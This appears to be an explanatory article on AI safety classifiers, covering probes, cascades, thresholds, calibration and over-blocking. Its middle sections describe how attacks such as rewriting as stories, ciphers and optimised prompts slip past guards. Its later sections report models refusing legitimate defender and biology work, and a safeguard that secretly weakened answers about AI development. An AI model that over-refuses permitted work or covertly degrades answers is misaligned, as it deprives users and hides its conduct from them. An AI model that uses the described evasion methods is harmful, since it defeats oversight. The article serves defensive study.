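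An activation probe makes the first stage much cheaper because it uses numbers that the chatbot has already computed. The simplest kind is linear. At each token t, the probe multiplies the chatbot's activations by learned weights and adds a constant:

z_t = w · a_t + b

Here a_t is a long list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is the constant. The sigmoid function turns z_t into a score. Cunningham and colleagues used activations from every layer of the chatbot, because performance fell when they left layers out.

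A single odd token can produce a very high score, which matters because one flag is enough to stop a reply. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged z over 16 consecutive tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose one token in a harmless reply has z = 8 and the 15 before it have z = −3. That token alone would score above 0.999, but the average over all 16 is −2.3, which gives a score of 0.09. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it stores only one number between tokens.

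Each label covers a whole exchange, so with the ordinary loss the probe, like the 2025 reply classifier, gives a harmless opening a middling score if such openings sometimes lead to harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the loss at each token by how harmful the probe considers the text there:

L = Σ v_t × BCE(y, sigmoid(z̄_t)), where v_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ)

BCE is binary cross-entropy and y is the label of the exchange. The sum in the denominator runs over all token positions s, so the weights v_t add up to 1. The constant τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

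Consider two positions in a scam, one in the polite opening with z̄ = −4 and one in the request for money with z̄ = 3. The loss at the opening is 4.02, because the probe scores it as harmless while the label is "harmful". With equal weights, the average loss is 2.03, and nearly all of it comes from the opening. The new weighting gives the opening less than 0.1% of the weight, and the loss falls to 0.05. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

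In a harmless reply, the same weighting concentrates the loss on any passage that the probe wrongly scores as harmful. In Anthropic's tests, this weighting performed better than the running maximum used in the 2025 system.

### What a probe costs and which mistakes it makes

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

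Extracting the activations from a running chatbot also takes time. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard from Alibaba that reads the activations of the model it protects, using either a simple classifier or a small network that retains information from earlier tokens. A badly timed data transfer can hold up many users' requests at once and add far more delay than the guard's own calculations. With careful scheduling, the guard added 0.82–2.26% to the running time of a 122-billion-parameter model. On a 9-billion-parameter model, its average F1 on text prompts was 0.836, close to Qwen3Guard's.

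Anthropic tested its probe on about 7,000 exchanges collected from people trying to break its classifiers. The attack success rate was about 1.4%, lower than for the cascade's lightweight first stage and almost as low as for its second stage. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions.

The probe also ranked the attacks differently from the separate classifiers. Its rankings correlated less with the second-stage classifier's than the two separate classifiers' rankings did with each other. This is probably because a separate classifier has to interpret the text from scratch, while a probe uses the chatbot's internal representation of it. The training data doesn't explain the difference, since it was much the same for the probe and the separate classifiers.

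Averaging the z values of the probe and the second-stage classifier lowered the attack success rate well below that of either one alone. Averaging the two separate classifiers helped much less. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair on the same attacks they used for the test, so the results may slightly overstate the benefit, but equal weights worked almost as well for the pair that included the probe.

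The final system uses the probe as the first stage of a cascade. The probe checks everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier finetuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final value combines both opinions:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined result is 0.65, which converts to a score of 0.66. The second stage can therefore lower the probe's result without overriding it.

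### Four systems compared

The table covers Anthropic's four designs. "Vulnerabilities" are the high-risk ones that participants found, and the cost of the older design is 100.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 100,000 queries | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
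| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The large drop in compute fits the design, since the final system's figure of 3.5 is close to what running only the second stage on 5.5% of traffic would require. During a month of scoring real conversations without blocking them, the system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or one query in 2,000.

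Cunningham and colleagues contrast this 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, which is a fairer comparison. The final system refused slightly more than the plain cascade.

The evidence on security is weaker because the tests found too few vulnerabilities to firmly separate the systems. The exchange classifier received about 25% of the queries in the first two tests. If it were as easy to break as the older design, there would still be about a 25% chance that it had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities. The same calculation for the final system and the older design gives about 15%.

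Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If nothing had improved, the chance of a result that low would be about 4.5%. This is some evidence that reading the whole exchange helps, but the newer systems also differ in other ways, including their underlying models. The calculation also treats the vulnerabilities as independent, although one person may have found several with related methods.

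Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with the grading rules, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. These changes probably made participants more effective, which would mean the table understates the improvement. The new questions could have had the opposite effect if they were harder to get answered.

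In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, nobody in the reward programme got the final system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the plain cascade, according to a footnote, but they needed automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether the same experts attacked the final system.

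### Layered monitors at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has also used a two-tier monitor for biology. Cunningham and colleagues base their description of it on OpenAI's 2025 reports on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, so the design may have changed since. A fast classifier first picks out texts about biology, and a second classifier that takes more compute then checks those texts. Anthropic's first stage screens for signs of an attack rather than for a topic.

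A topic is usually easier to recognise than a harmful aim, so a topic classifier can probably achieve high recall. But it will also escalate many ordinary biology questions, and it may miss text that hides its subject. The second tier matters because many biology questions can be answered safely or dangerously. A general answer may be fine when a detailed one isn't, so OpenAI trained GPT-5 itself to focus on whether its answer is safe instead of classifying the user's intent.

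Google uses probes in its Gemini chatbots to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that very long prompts were a major problem. Programmers may paste in entire codebases, and a probe that averages its scores over a million tokens can miss a harmful request among them. A linear probe of this kind, trained on short prompts, missed 99% of attacks hidden in long ones.

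Training on long prompts fixed most of this but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues got a similar result more cheaply by changing how the probe combines its scores. The probe they selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens (Anthropic's uses 16) and takes the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Taking the highest score can easily cause false alarms, because in a million tokens there are many chances for a score to be wrongly high. One variant caught every attack in a long prompt but flagged 82% of the harmless prompts.

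The next table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model following written instructions to spot such requests.

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Attacks that develop over a conversation missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
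| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The probe was better at recognising known jailbreaks and passing harmless security questions, while the language model was better at following stories and conversations. These different strengths make them good candidates for a cascade. In Google's version, the probe blocks prompts with very high scores, passes those with very low ones, and sends the rest to the language model.

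Kramár and colleagues measured a weighted error that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. A cascade had the lowest error when it sent about 8% of the prompts to the language model. Even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much to run as the language model alone had a lower error. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

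Google's probes read prompts but not replies, so they don't address the weakness that led Anthropic to use classifiers that read the whole exchange. Kramár and colleagues also say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### When does a second classifier add anything?

Karne found that no pair of classifiers beat the best single guard when he flagged a request if either classifier did and kept total false positives at 1%. Anthropic's results seem to conflict with this finding, but classifiers can miss many of the same harmful requests and still work better together than alone.

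Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use a standard formula for the probability that two classifiers both miss the same harmful text:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of harmful texts that each classifier misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If both miss 20% and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of harmful texts get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both, which is three times as many but still fewer than the 20% that get past either classifier alone. The second classifier adds nothing only when it misses everything the first one misses.

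The gain from combining classifiers has to be large enough to justify the extra false alarms. At their original thresholds, Karne's best pair of guards let through 108 of the 344 requests, compared with about 79 if their misses had been independent. Most of the pair's gain over the better guard alone came from flagging more harmless prompts.

Averaging partly avoids this problem, because a mild false alarm from one classifier no longer blocks the text by itself. When Karne averaged the rankings of Qwen3Guard and his linear probe, 225 requests got through, compared with 245 and 270 for the two separately. Anthropic found the same kind of improvement, although the best single guard still did better. Averaging beat both classifiers in 7 of the 21 pairs.

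Averaging works badly when one member is much weaker. Every pair that included Llama Guard 3, the weakest of Karne's classifiers, did worse than its stronger member. Anthropic's probe and separate classifier were almost equally good, which probably helped. They were also trained on large sets of examples about one field, whereas Karne's probes were trained on 3,000 prompts on many subjects.

A classifier that helps against one kind of attack may do nothing against another. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, including a guard model and two probes, on an older 7-billion-parameter chatbot. One of the probes blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful prompts but none of those that a search program had optimised against it. The program succeeded 74% of the time without any safeguard, 3% against the guard model, and at least 65% against each of the other six.

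Even the guard model's result depended on the attacker. When a language model rewrote its own prompts instead, 19% succeeded against the guard. The full stack refused 83% of harmless prompts, whereas separate tests of its parts had predicted 60%, so an operator has to test the assembled system too.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that two classifiers can miss the same attacks without working alike, because some requests are easier than others to get answered. Among the pairs without the guard model, accounting for these differences between requests removed 71% of the correlation between successful attacks. Adding a classifier of a different design may therefore help less than expected if the same requests remain easy for attackers.

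Karne's classifiers all judged the prompt alone. An indirectly worded request may show few signs of harm, even when the chatbot's answer states the harmful instructions plainly. A classifier that reads the whole exchange, including the answer, might catch some of the requests that all of his classifiers missed. Neither Karne nor Anthropic has tested this directly.

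## How is the threshold between missed harm and false alarms chosen?

An operator has to choose the threshold score at which the system acts, however many classifiers it combines. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but causes more false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on the base rate, the share of all texts that are harmful.

Suppose a chatbot company receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate at a low threshold, and 70% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate at a high one. The table also shows the results if only 10 of the million messages are harmful.

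| Harmful messages | Threshold | Harmful ones caught | Harmless ones flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Low | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1,000 | High | 700 | about 500 | 58% |
| 10 | Low | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 10 | High | 7 | about 500 | 1.4% |

A 1% false positive rate sounds low, but in the first case there are 999 harmless messages for every harmful one, so more than nine flags in ten are wrong. The reason is easiest to see in odds, where b is the base rate:

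odds that a flagged text is harmful = [b / (1 − b)] × [recall / false positive rate]

The second factor is 90 at the low threshold and 1,400 at the high one. Perfect recall would raise the 90 only to 100, so any large gain in precision has to come from a lower false positive rate.

With only 10 harmful messages, even the high threshold produces about 72 flags for each harmful message caught. Blocking every flagged message would be hard to justify, but a second classifier or a human reviewer could check them.

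### Putting a price on each mistake

In the first case, moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 200 more harmful messages and flags about 9,500 more harmless ones, or about 47 for each extra catch. With 10 harmful messages in the million, it adds about 4,750 false alarms for each extra catch. To decide whether to use the low threshold, the operator has to compare the harm done by a false alarm, C_FP, with the harm done by a miss, C_FN.

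Suppose a text has probability p of being harmful. Flagging it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so flagging costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. Passing it costs p × C_FN on average. Flagging is therefore cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the company considers a missed request for weapons instructions 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It should block a type of message even if only one in 500 such messages is harmful. A forum might consider it four times as bad to delete a harmless post as to leave an insult up, because readers can report the insult. Its threshold for insults would be 4/5, or 80%.

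The weights given to the two errors here are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. But every threshold implies a ratio between them, even if nobody chose it deliberately. If the forum's scores are accurate probabilities, its threshold of 0.7 implies that a false alarm is 2.3 times as bad as a miss.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the system does with a flag. A short delay for a second check harms a user much less than losing an account, so an operator can set a low threshold for checking and a high one for banning. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds to correct a chatbot's refusals. If the chatbot answered a prompt that scores above the upper threshold, the system replaces the answer with a refusal. If the chatbot refused a prompt that scores below the lower threshold, the system has it try again. The system keeps the original reply for scores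 in between.

### When is a score a probability?

The cost rule works only if p is the real probability of harm. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Many classifiers aren't calibrated, partly because developers often train them on data in which about half the texts are harmful.

For a classifier trained on such balanced data, a score of 0.9 means at best that the text is nine times as typical of harmful messages as of harmless ones. If only one message in 1,000 is harmful, the odds that a message with this score is harmful are 9 × 1/999, a probability of about 0.9%. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.5 is then treating a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be reasonable for messages about weapons, but it is hard to justify for insults.

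LLaDA-Guard compares how probable a text is under each of two labels, and its default threshold assumes that both labels are equally common. Lek and colleagues note that the true proportions are often unknown in real use. An operator can still choose the highest false positive rate it will accept and set the threshold to match. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, a threshold on the exact ratio of the text's probabilities under the two labels gives the highest possible recall at any chosen false positive rate. LLaDA-Guard only estimates this ratio, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

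The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort verdicts into bins by how confident the classifier was, then compare its average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

Here n_k is the number of verdicts in bin k and N is the total. Suppose a guard gives 60 verdicts with an average confidence of 95% and gets 85% of them right. It gives another 40 with an average confidence of 60% and gets 65% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

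LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 8.75% over the test sets, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. Lek and colleagues also counted wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, which an average can hide. LLaDA-Guard had fewer of them than the other leading guards.

Developers can often reduce calibration error without retraining. In temperature scaling, they divide the number z that goes into the sigmoid function by a constant T, which they choose using labelled examples. If z is 3, setting T to 2 lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.82. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) used this method on ResponseGuard, a guard for chatbots that handle images as well as text, and reduced its calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%.

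Good calibration lets an operator identify the cases that need a second opinion. Setting aside the half of cases where ResponseGuard was least confident cut its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%.

A classifier with a low expected calibration error (ECE) can still be useless. If it gave every message a score equal to the base rate of harm, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't separate harmful messages from harmless ones. ECE also averages over all verdicts, whereas a 0.1% threshold for weapons content depends on whether texts with scores near 0.1% are harmful about once in 1,000 times, which few test sets are large enough to check.

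### What AUROC and F1 hide

Testers can avoid choosing a threshold by plotting recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. This plot is called the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC.

AUROC gives equal weight to all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, although operators may use only those below 1%. That range makes up a hundredth of the graph's width, so it can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. Consider two extreme classifiers:

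- Classifier A catches nothing until its false positive rate reaches 1%, then catches everything. Its AUROC is 0.99.
- Classifier B catches 90% of harmful texts with no false alarms at all, and the rest only gradually as the false positive rate rises to 100%. Its AUROC is 0.95.

Classifier A has the higher AUROC, but it would be useless to an operator who needs a false positive rate below 1%, while classifier B would be excellent.

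F1 has a different problem, because it measures performance at only one threshold. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard ranked prompts better than LLaDA-Guard, with an AUPRC of 0.90 against 0.85, but at a threshold of 0.5 its F1 was lower, at 68.9 against 77.6. The smallest ShieldGemma model ranked one set of replies well, with an AUPRC of 0.91, but its F1 was only 26.2 because 0.5 was a poor threshold for separating them.

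Moving the threshold can fix that problem only if the scores vary enough. Na compared ResponseGuard, which gives a score without writing any reasoning, with GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter guard that reasons before giving a verdict. Their F1 scores on harmful replies were almost the same (77.3 and 76.6). But 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's scores were at 0 or 1, and at a false positive rate of 1% it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

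Suppose a guard gives a score of exactly 1 to 80% of harmful texts and 3% of harmless ones. It can flag all of these texts or none, so no threshold can catch harmful texts while keeping the false positive rate to 1%. Temperature scaling wouldn't help, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

Na tested only one reasoning guard, on benchmarks that combine text and images, and didn't report ResponseGuard's own recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. But the result agrees with the steep drop Chegini and colleagues found in a text-only reasoning guard.

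### Eighteen guards compared on both errors

*TRACE* reports both kinds of error for 18 guards on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts. The larger PolyGuard model had the best balance, missing 9.6% of harmful prompts and flagging 9.1% of harmless ones. On replies, Alibaba's larger YuFeng-XGuard model missed 10.6% of harmful ones and flagged 14.8% of harmless ones.

Other guards made mostly one kind of error. The ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 flagged a lot of harmless text, while WildGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard and the newer large Llama Guards mainly missed harmful text. The guards were not set to the same false positive rate, so these results can't be used to rank them.

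The results can reverse between tests. In Lek and colleagues' tests, the smallest ShieldGemma model seldom flagged anything, and it correctly passed 97.5% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. The difference from *TRACE* probably comes from the instructions each team gave the model or the way they interpreted its verdicts. How strict a guard is can therefore depend as much on its setup as on its training.

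The high F1 scores in *TRACE* also depend on its base rate of harmful prompts, which is 57%. PolyGuard's F1 there was 91.2. With the same error rates on the million messages above, it would catch about 904 of the 1,000 harmful messages but also flag about 91,000 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 1% and its F1 about 2.

*TRACE* also contains prompts written in a code or cipher. PolyGuard's F1 on these was 4.6, and the best score was 55.0, from the larger Llama Guard 3. Two ShieldGemma models of different sizes both scored exactly 47.3, probably because they flagged every encoded prompt. Even the best guard was therefore hardly better than a rule that blocks all such prompts.

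The labels for these prompts may also be unreliable. If the ShieldGemma models flagged everything, a score of 47.3 implies that only about 31% of the encoded prompts were labeled harmful, even though they came from a collection of harmful prompts. Three language models assigned the labels by majority vote, and they may have failed to decode many of the prompts.

### A threshold set on one population fails on another

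A threshold that flags 1% of one set of harmless texts will flag 1% of later harmless texts only if the classifier gives them similar scores. When Karne set his guards' thresholds to flag 1% of one collection of harmless prompts, the guards flagged 2.0–3.6% of another.

The difference can be much larger. *PGuard* reports how often several guards flagged harmless prompts from four collections. Alpaca contains simple instructions written by a language model, and WildChat contains real people's conversations with a chatbot. XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless prompts that look harmful.

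| Guard | Alpaca | WildChat | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (strict mode) | 0.43% | 13.02% | 12.88% | 7.71% |
| WildGuard | 0.62% | 5.47% | 1.07% | 8.64% |
| PolyGuard | 0.55% | 14.98% | 3.82% | 8.72% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.24% | 10.32% | 7.65% | 0.30% |
| PGuard (one version) | 0.37% | 7.14% | 14.49% | 12.77% |

YuFeng-XGuard flagged 43 times as large a share of WildChat as of Alpaca. An operator who tested it only on Alpaca would greatly underestimate how often it flags text from real users. Some of the WildChat flags may be correct, though, because real conversations include harmful requests and *PGuard* doesn't explain how its developers removed them.

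No single correction would work for every guard, because guards differ in which benchmark they flag more often. WildGuard's flag rate was eight times as high on OR-Bench as on XSTest, while YuFeng-XGuard's was about 25 times as high on XSTest as on OR-Bench.

A change of population can affect recall as well. If attackers start rewording their requests, more harmful texts fall below the same threshold.

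Checking a reply more often also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a classifier checks a reply after each of its 20 sentences, with a 1% chance of wrongly flagging it each time. If the errors were independent, the classifier would interrupt 18% of harmless replies. Na tested ResponseGuard in this way with a threshold of 0.5. It stopped 95% of harmful replies before they finished but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. If a system checks replies as they appear, its operator should therefore measure false alarms over whole replies rather than at each check.

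Separate thresholds can deal with some of these differences. PGuard's developers set separate thresholds for each category of harm, for prompts and replies, and for text with and without images. In one version, the threshold for text prompts is 0.74 for dangerous weapons and 0.10 for threats, while the threshold for threats in replies is 0.90. The developers chose these values using labelled validation data, so the differences probably reflect how the model scores each category. They don't necessarily mean that missing a threat in a prompt is far worse than missing a request about weapons, as the cost rule would imply.

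### How much harmless text does it take?

Each separate threshold needs its own sample of harmless text, and low false positive rates need large samples. If a guard flags none of n harmless texts, its true false positive rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% therefore takes about 6,000 harmless texts with no flags. Estimating a rate of 0.05% to within about a fifth of its value takes around 100 false alarms, or about 200,000 harmless texts. XSTest, with 250 safe prompts, is far too small for either purpose.

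Real traffic provides enough text, but most of it is unlabelled. The share of all traffic that a classifier flags includes correct flags, so it can be higher than the false positive rate. At the high threshold in the first example, the classifier flags 0.12% of all messages, but its false positive rate is 0.05%. Anthropic's figure of 0.05% for its final system is also a share of all traffic, so if some of those flags were correct, the false positive rate was slightly lower.

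### What better training can change

Changing the threshold only moves the classifier along its ROC curve, whereas better training can raise the whole curve, so that the classifier catches more harm at the same false positive rate.

Comparing error rates before and after training doesn't always show which of these happened. When Zhu and colleagues added evasive comments to DistilBERT's training data, it missed fewer toxic comments but raised more false alarms. Lowering the threshold could have had a similar effect. Karne avoided this problem by resetting the threshold after each finetuning run. His guard's recall on the requests the chatbot answered rose while the false positive rate stayed the same, so training had improved the curve for those requests and that kind of harmless traffic.

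The same training raised the false-alarm rate on XSTest. Each combination of harmful and harmless texts has its own curve, and training can improve one curve while making another worse. An operator should therefore measure the curve again on its own traffic after every training run and choose a new threshold.

Training cannot teach a classifier to separate identical texts. Suppose 50 people send a chatbot the same question and one of them intends to cause harm. A classifier that receives only the question has to give all 50 the same score, and the calibrated score is 0.02. At that score, blocking the question minimizes expected harm only if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. To treat the 50 people differently, the classifier would need more information, such as the rest of each conversation.

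## Who is wrongly blocked in real use, and what goes unchecked?

A false positive rate is an average, and some people are wrongly flagged much more often than others. A classifier that flags 0.1% of harmless messages may never interrupt someone who asks a chatbot for recipes, but may interrupt a virologist every day. It is most likely to flag harmless text that resembles its harmful training examples, and people's messages may resemble those examples because of how they speak or the work they do.

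### Dialect and identity terms

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known early study of dialect. It examined several widely used collections of labelled tweets and found that annotators had marked tweets in African American English as toxic more often than others. Classifiers trained on this data learned the pattern and labelled tweets in the dialect, and tweets by people who described themselves as African American, as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets.

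Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment with annotators, because a higher flag rate doesn't prove that the flags are wrong. Annotators who were told that a tweet was probably in African American English were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Many of the original labels therefore seem to reflect annotators' unfamiliarity with the dialect. An ordinary held-out test can't reveal this problem, because its labels come from the same annotators, so wrong flags match wrong labels and are scored as correct.

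In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech, another case of the keyword shortcut. They too often flagged reclaimed slurs, speech that argued against hate, and harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed a lot of implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, so the same group can lose harmless posts and still receive abuse.

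### Defenders who sound like attackers

People who protect computer systems have to discuss attacks. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a study by the AI data company Scale of 2,390 requests to language models from a competition in which students defended live systems against professional attackers. Every request therefore had a legitimate purpose. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 43.8% of those about system hardening (making a system harder to break into), 34.3% of those about malware analysis and 18.9% of those about incident response. They refused none of the requests about log analysis, which seldom uses the vocabulary of attacks.

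These figures measure refusals by the models themselves, not flags from separate classifiers, but the errors look similar. The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request when it contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". Part of that difference may come from the tasks, since someone who analyses malware needs such words more often than someone who reads logs.

The study's rewriting test is more informative because it changed the wording but kept the task the same. When the researchers removed statements such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models seem to have treated these claims as a sign of danger, though it would be reasonable to ignore them because a model cannot check them.

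All the requests came from defenders, so a model that answered everything would have had a perfect score. The study therefore can't show how well the same models refuse attackers.

### Biology prompts that differ only in their target

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) included riskier requests for comparison. It has 47 sets of three prompts about protein design, and the prompts in each set share a task and differ only in the target. One set asks for a protein that binds to a human receptor, then to a tuberculosis protein, then to a bacterial toxin on a US government list of dangerous agents. The researchers call the three levels benign, borderline and dual-use (useful for both good and harmful ends).

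They sent each of the 141 prompts five times to 19 models in May 2026. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A third of the prompts were benign, so the strictest model must have refused at least 84% of those, even if it refused every other prompt.

The refusal rate alone says little about how well a model separates the levels. Weidener and colleagues therefore also report Youden's J:

J = recall − false positive rate

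J is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although six models refused more prompts overall. The model that refused 94.6% of prompts can't have scored above 0.16. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use prompts.

In *RefusalBench*, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, though accounting for the small number of models gives a range of 6 to 78. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals (99.8%) carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals came from the service around the model, not from the model's own reasoning. If so, the benchmark partly measures classifiers that are separate from the models.

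Its levels depend only on the target, which makes the dual-use results hard to judge. A protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote, so refusing to help design one isn't clearly correct. Refusals at the benign level are much easier to call mistakes.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but with added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it had deliberately made the classifiers stricter than ideal.

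According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's own apps automatically switched to a weaker model when a request was flagged. Developers who used the model through its API got a refusal, which is usually worse than a weaker answer, unless they had turned on the fallback.

Complaints began within hours. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the older model, though the same question later got a normal answer. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. Bai (2026), in *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*, quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, as saying that the model refused even to read a blog post if it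 touched on security. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, thought the system was reacting to keywords. These cases show what kinds of text the classifiers flagged, but not how often they flagged it.

A different safeguard caused the most anger. Fortune (2026) reported that when Fable 5 detected requests about developing advanced AI models, it gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, according to Bai. Critics objected mainly to the secrecy, since people can't report a mistake or switch to another tool if they don't know their answers were weakened. Within two days Anthropic agreed to make the intervention visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff", it told *Wired*, in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. However, a visible intervention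 also lets an adaptive attacker see that the classifier flagged the request.

Anthropic defended its broad classifiers by arguing that a miss could be catastrophic. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also explains that the company blocked almost all biology at first because building a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. That argument is reasonable for people who wanted the model for something else, but biologists got little from the earlier release.

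For cybersecurity, Anthropic later published the four categories that its classifiers are supposed to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
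| Benign | Debugging, incident response, analysing malware | Allow, apart from some false positives |

Anthropic knowingly blocks some harmless and low-risk requests, which it calls a "safety margin". It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, in effect lowering the threshold for blocking.

The table also shows that the system can block legitimate users for two reasons. If it stops someone from debugging a program, the classifier has made a mistake, and better training may fix it. If it stops a professional penetration tester, whose clients pay to have their own systems attacked, the classifier is applying the policy correctly, so only changing the policy or finding some way to identify the tester would help.

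### What changed after the complaints

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June and restored it at the start of July with a new classifier. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the classifier blocks, in more than 99% of cases, the jailbreak technique that prompted US export controls. That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks new ones.

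In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier on new data generated from it. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests then went to a weaker model about 85% less often. The change mainly helps patients, students and doctors, who ask about symptoms, lab results and basic biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, so Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

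In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for users of its coding tool. Part of this reduction comes from a policy change that lets the new model look for software vulnerabilities, though it still may not write exploits for them. The 60% therefore doesn't measure improvement in the classifier alone. The 85% figure for biology has a similar problem, since it counts all switches, including correct ones, and Anthropic doesn't report how much recall changed.

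The false positives probably also cost Anthropic business. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### Fewer automatic removals at Meta

Social platforms face the same choice with much more text. In January 2025, Meta announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that it would narrow its automated enforcement. Meta was removing millions of posts a day, less than 1% of the total, and thought one or two in ten of these removals might be mistakes.

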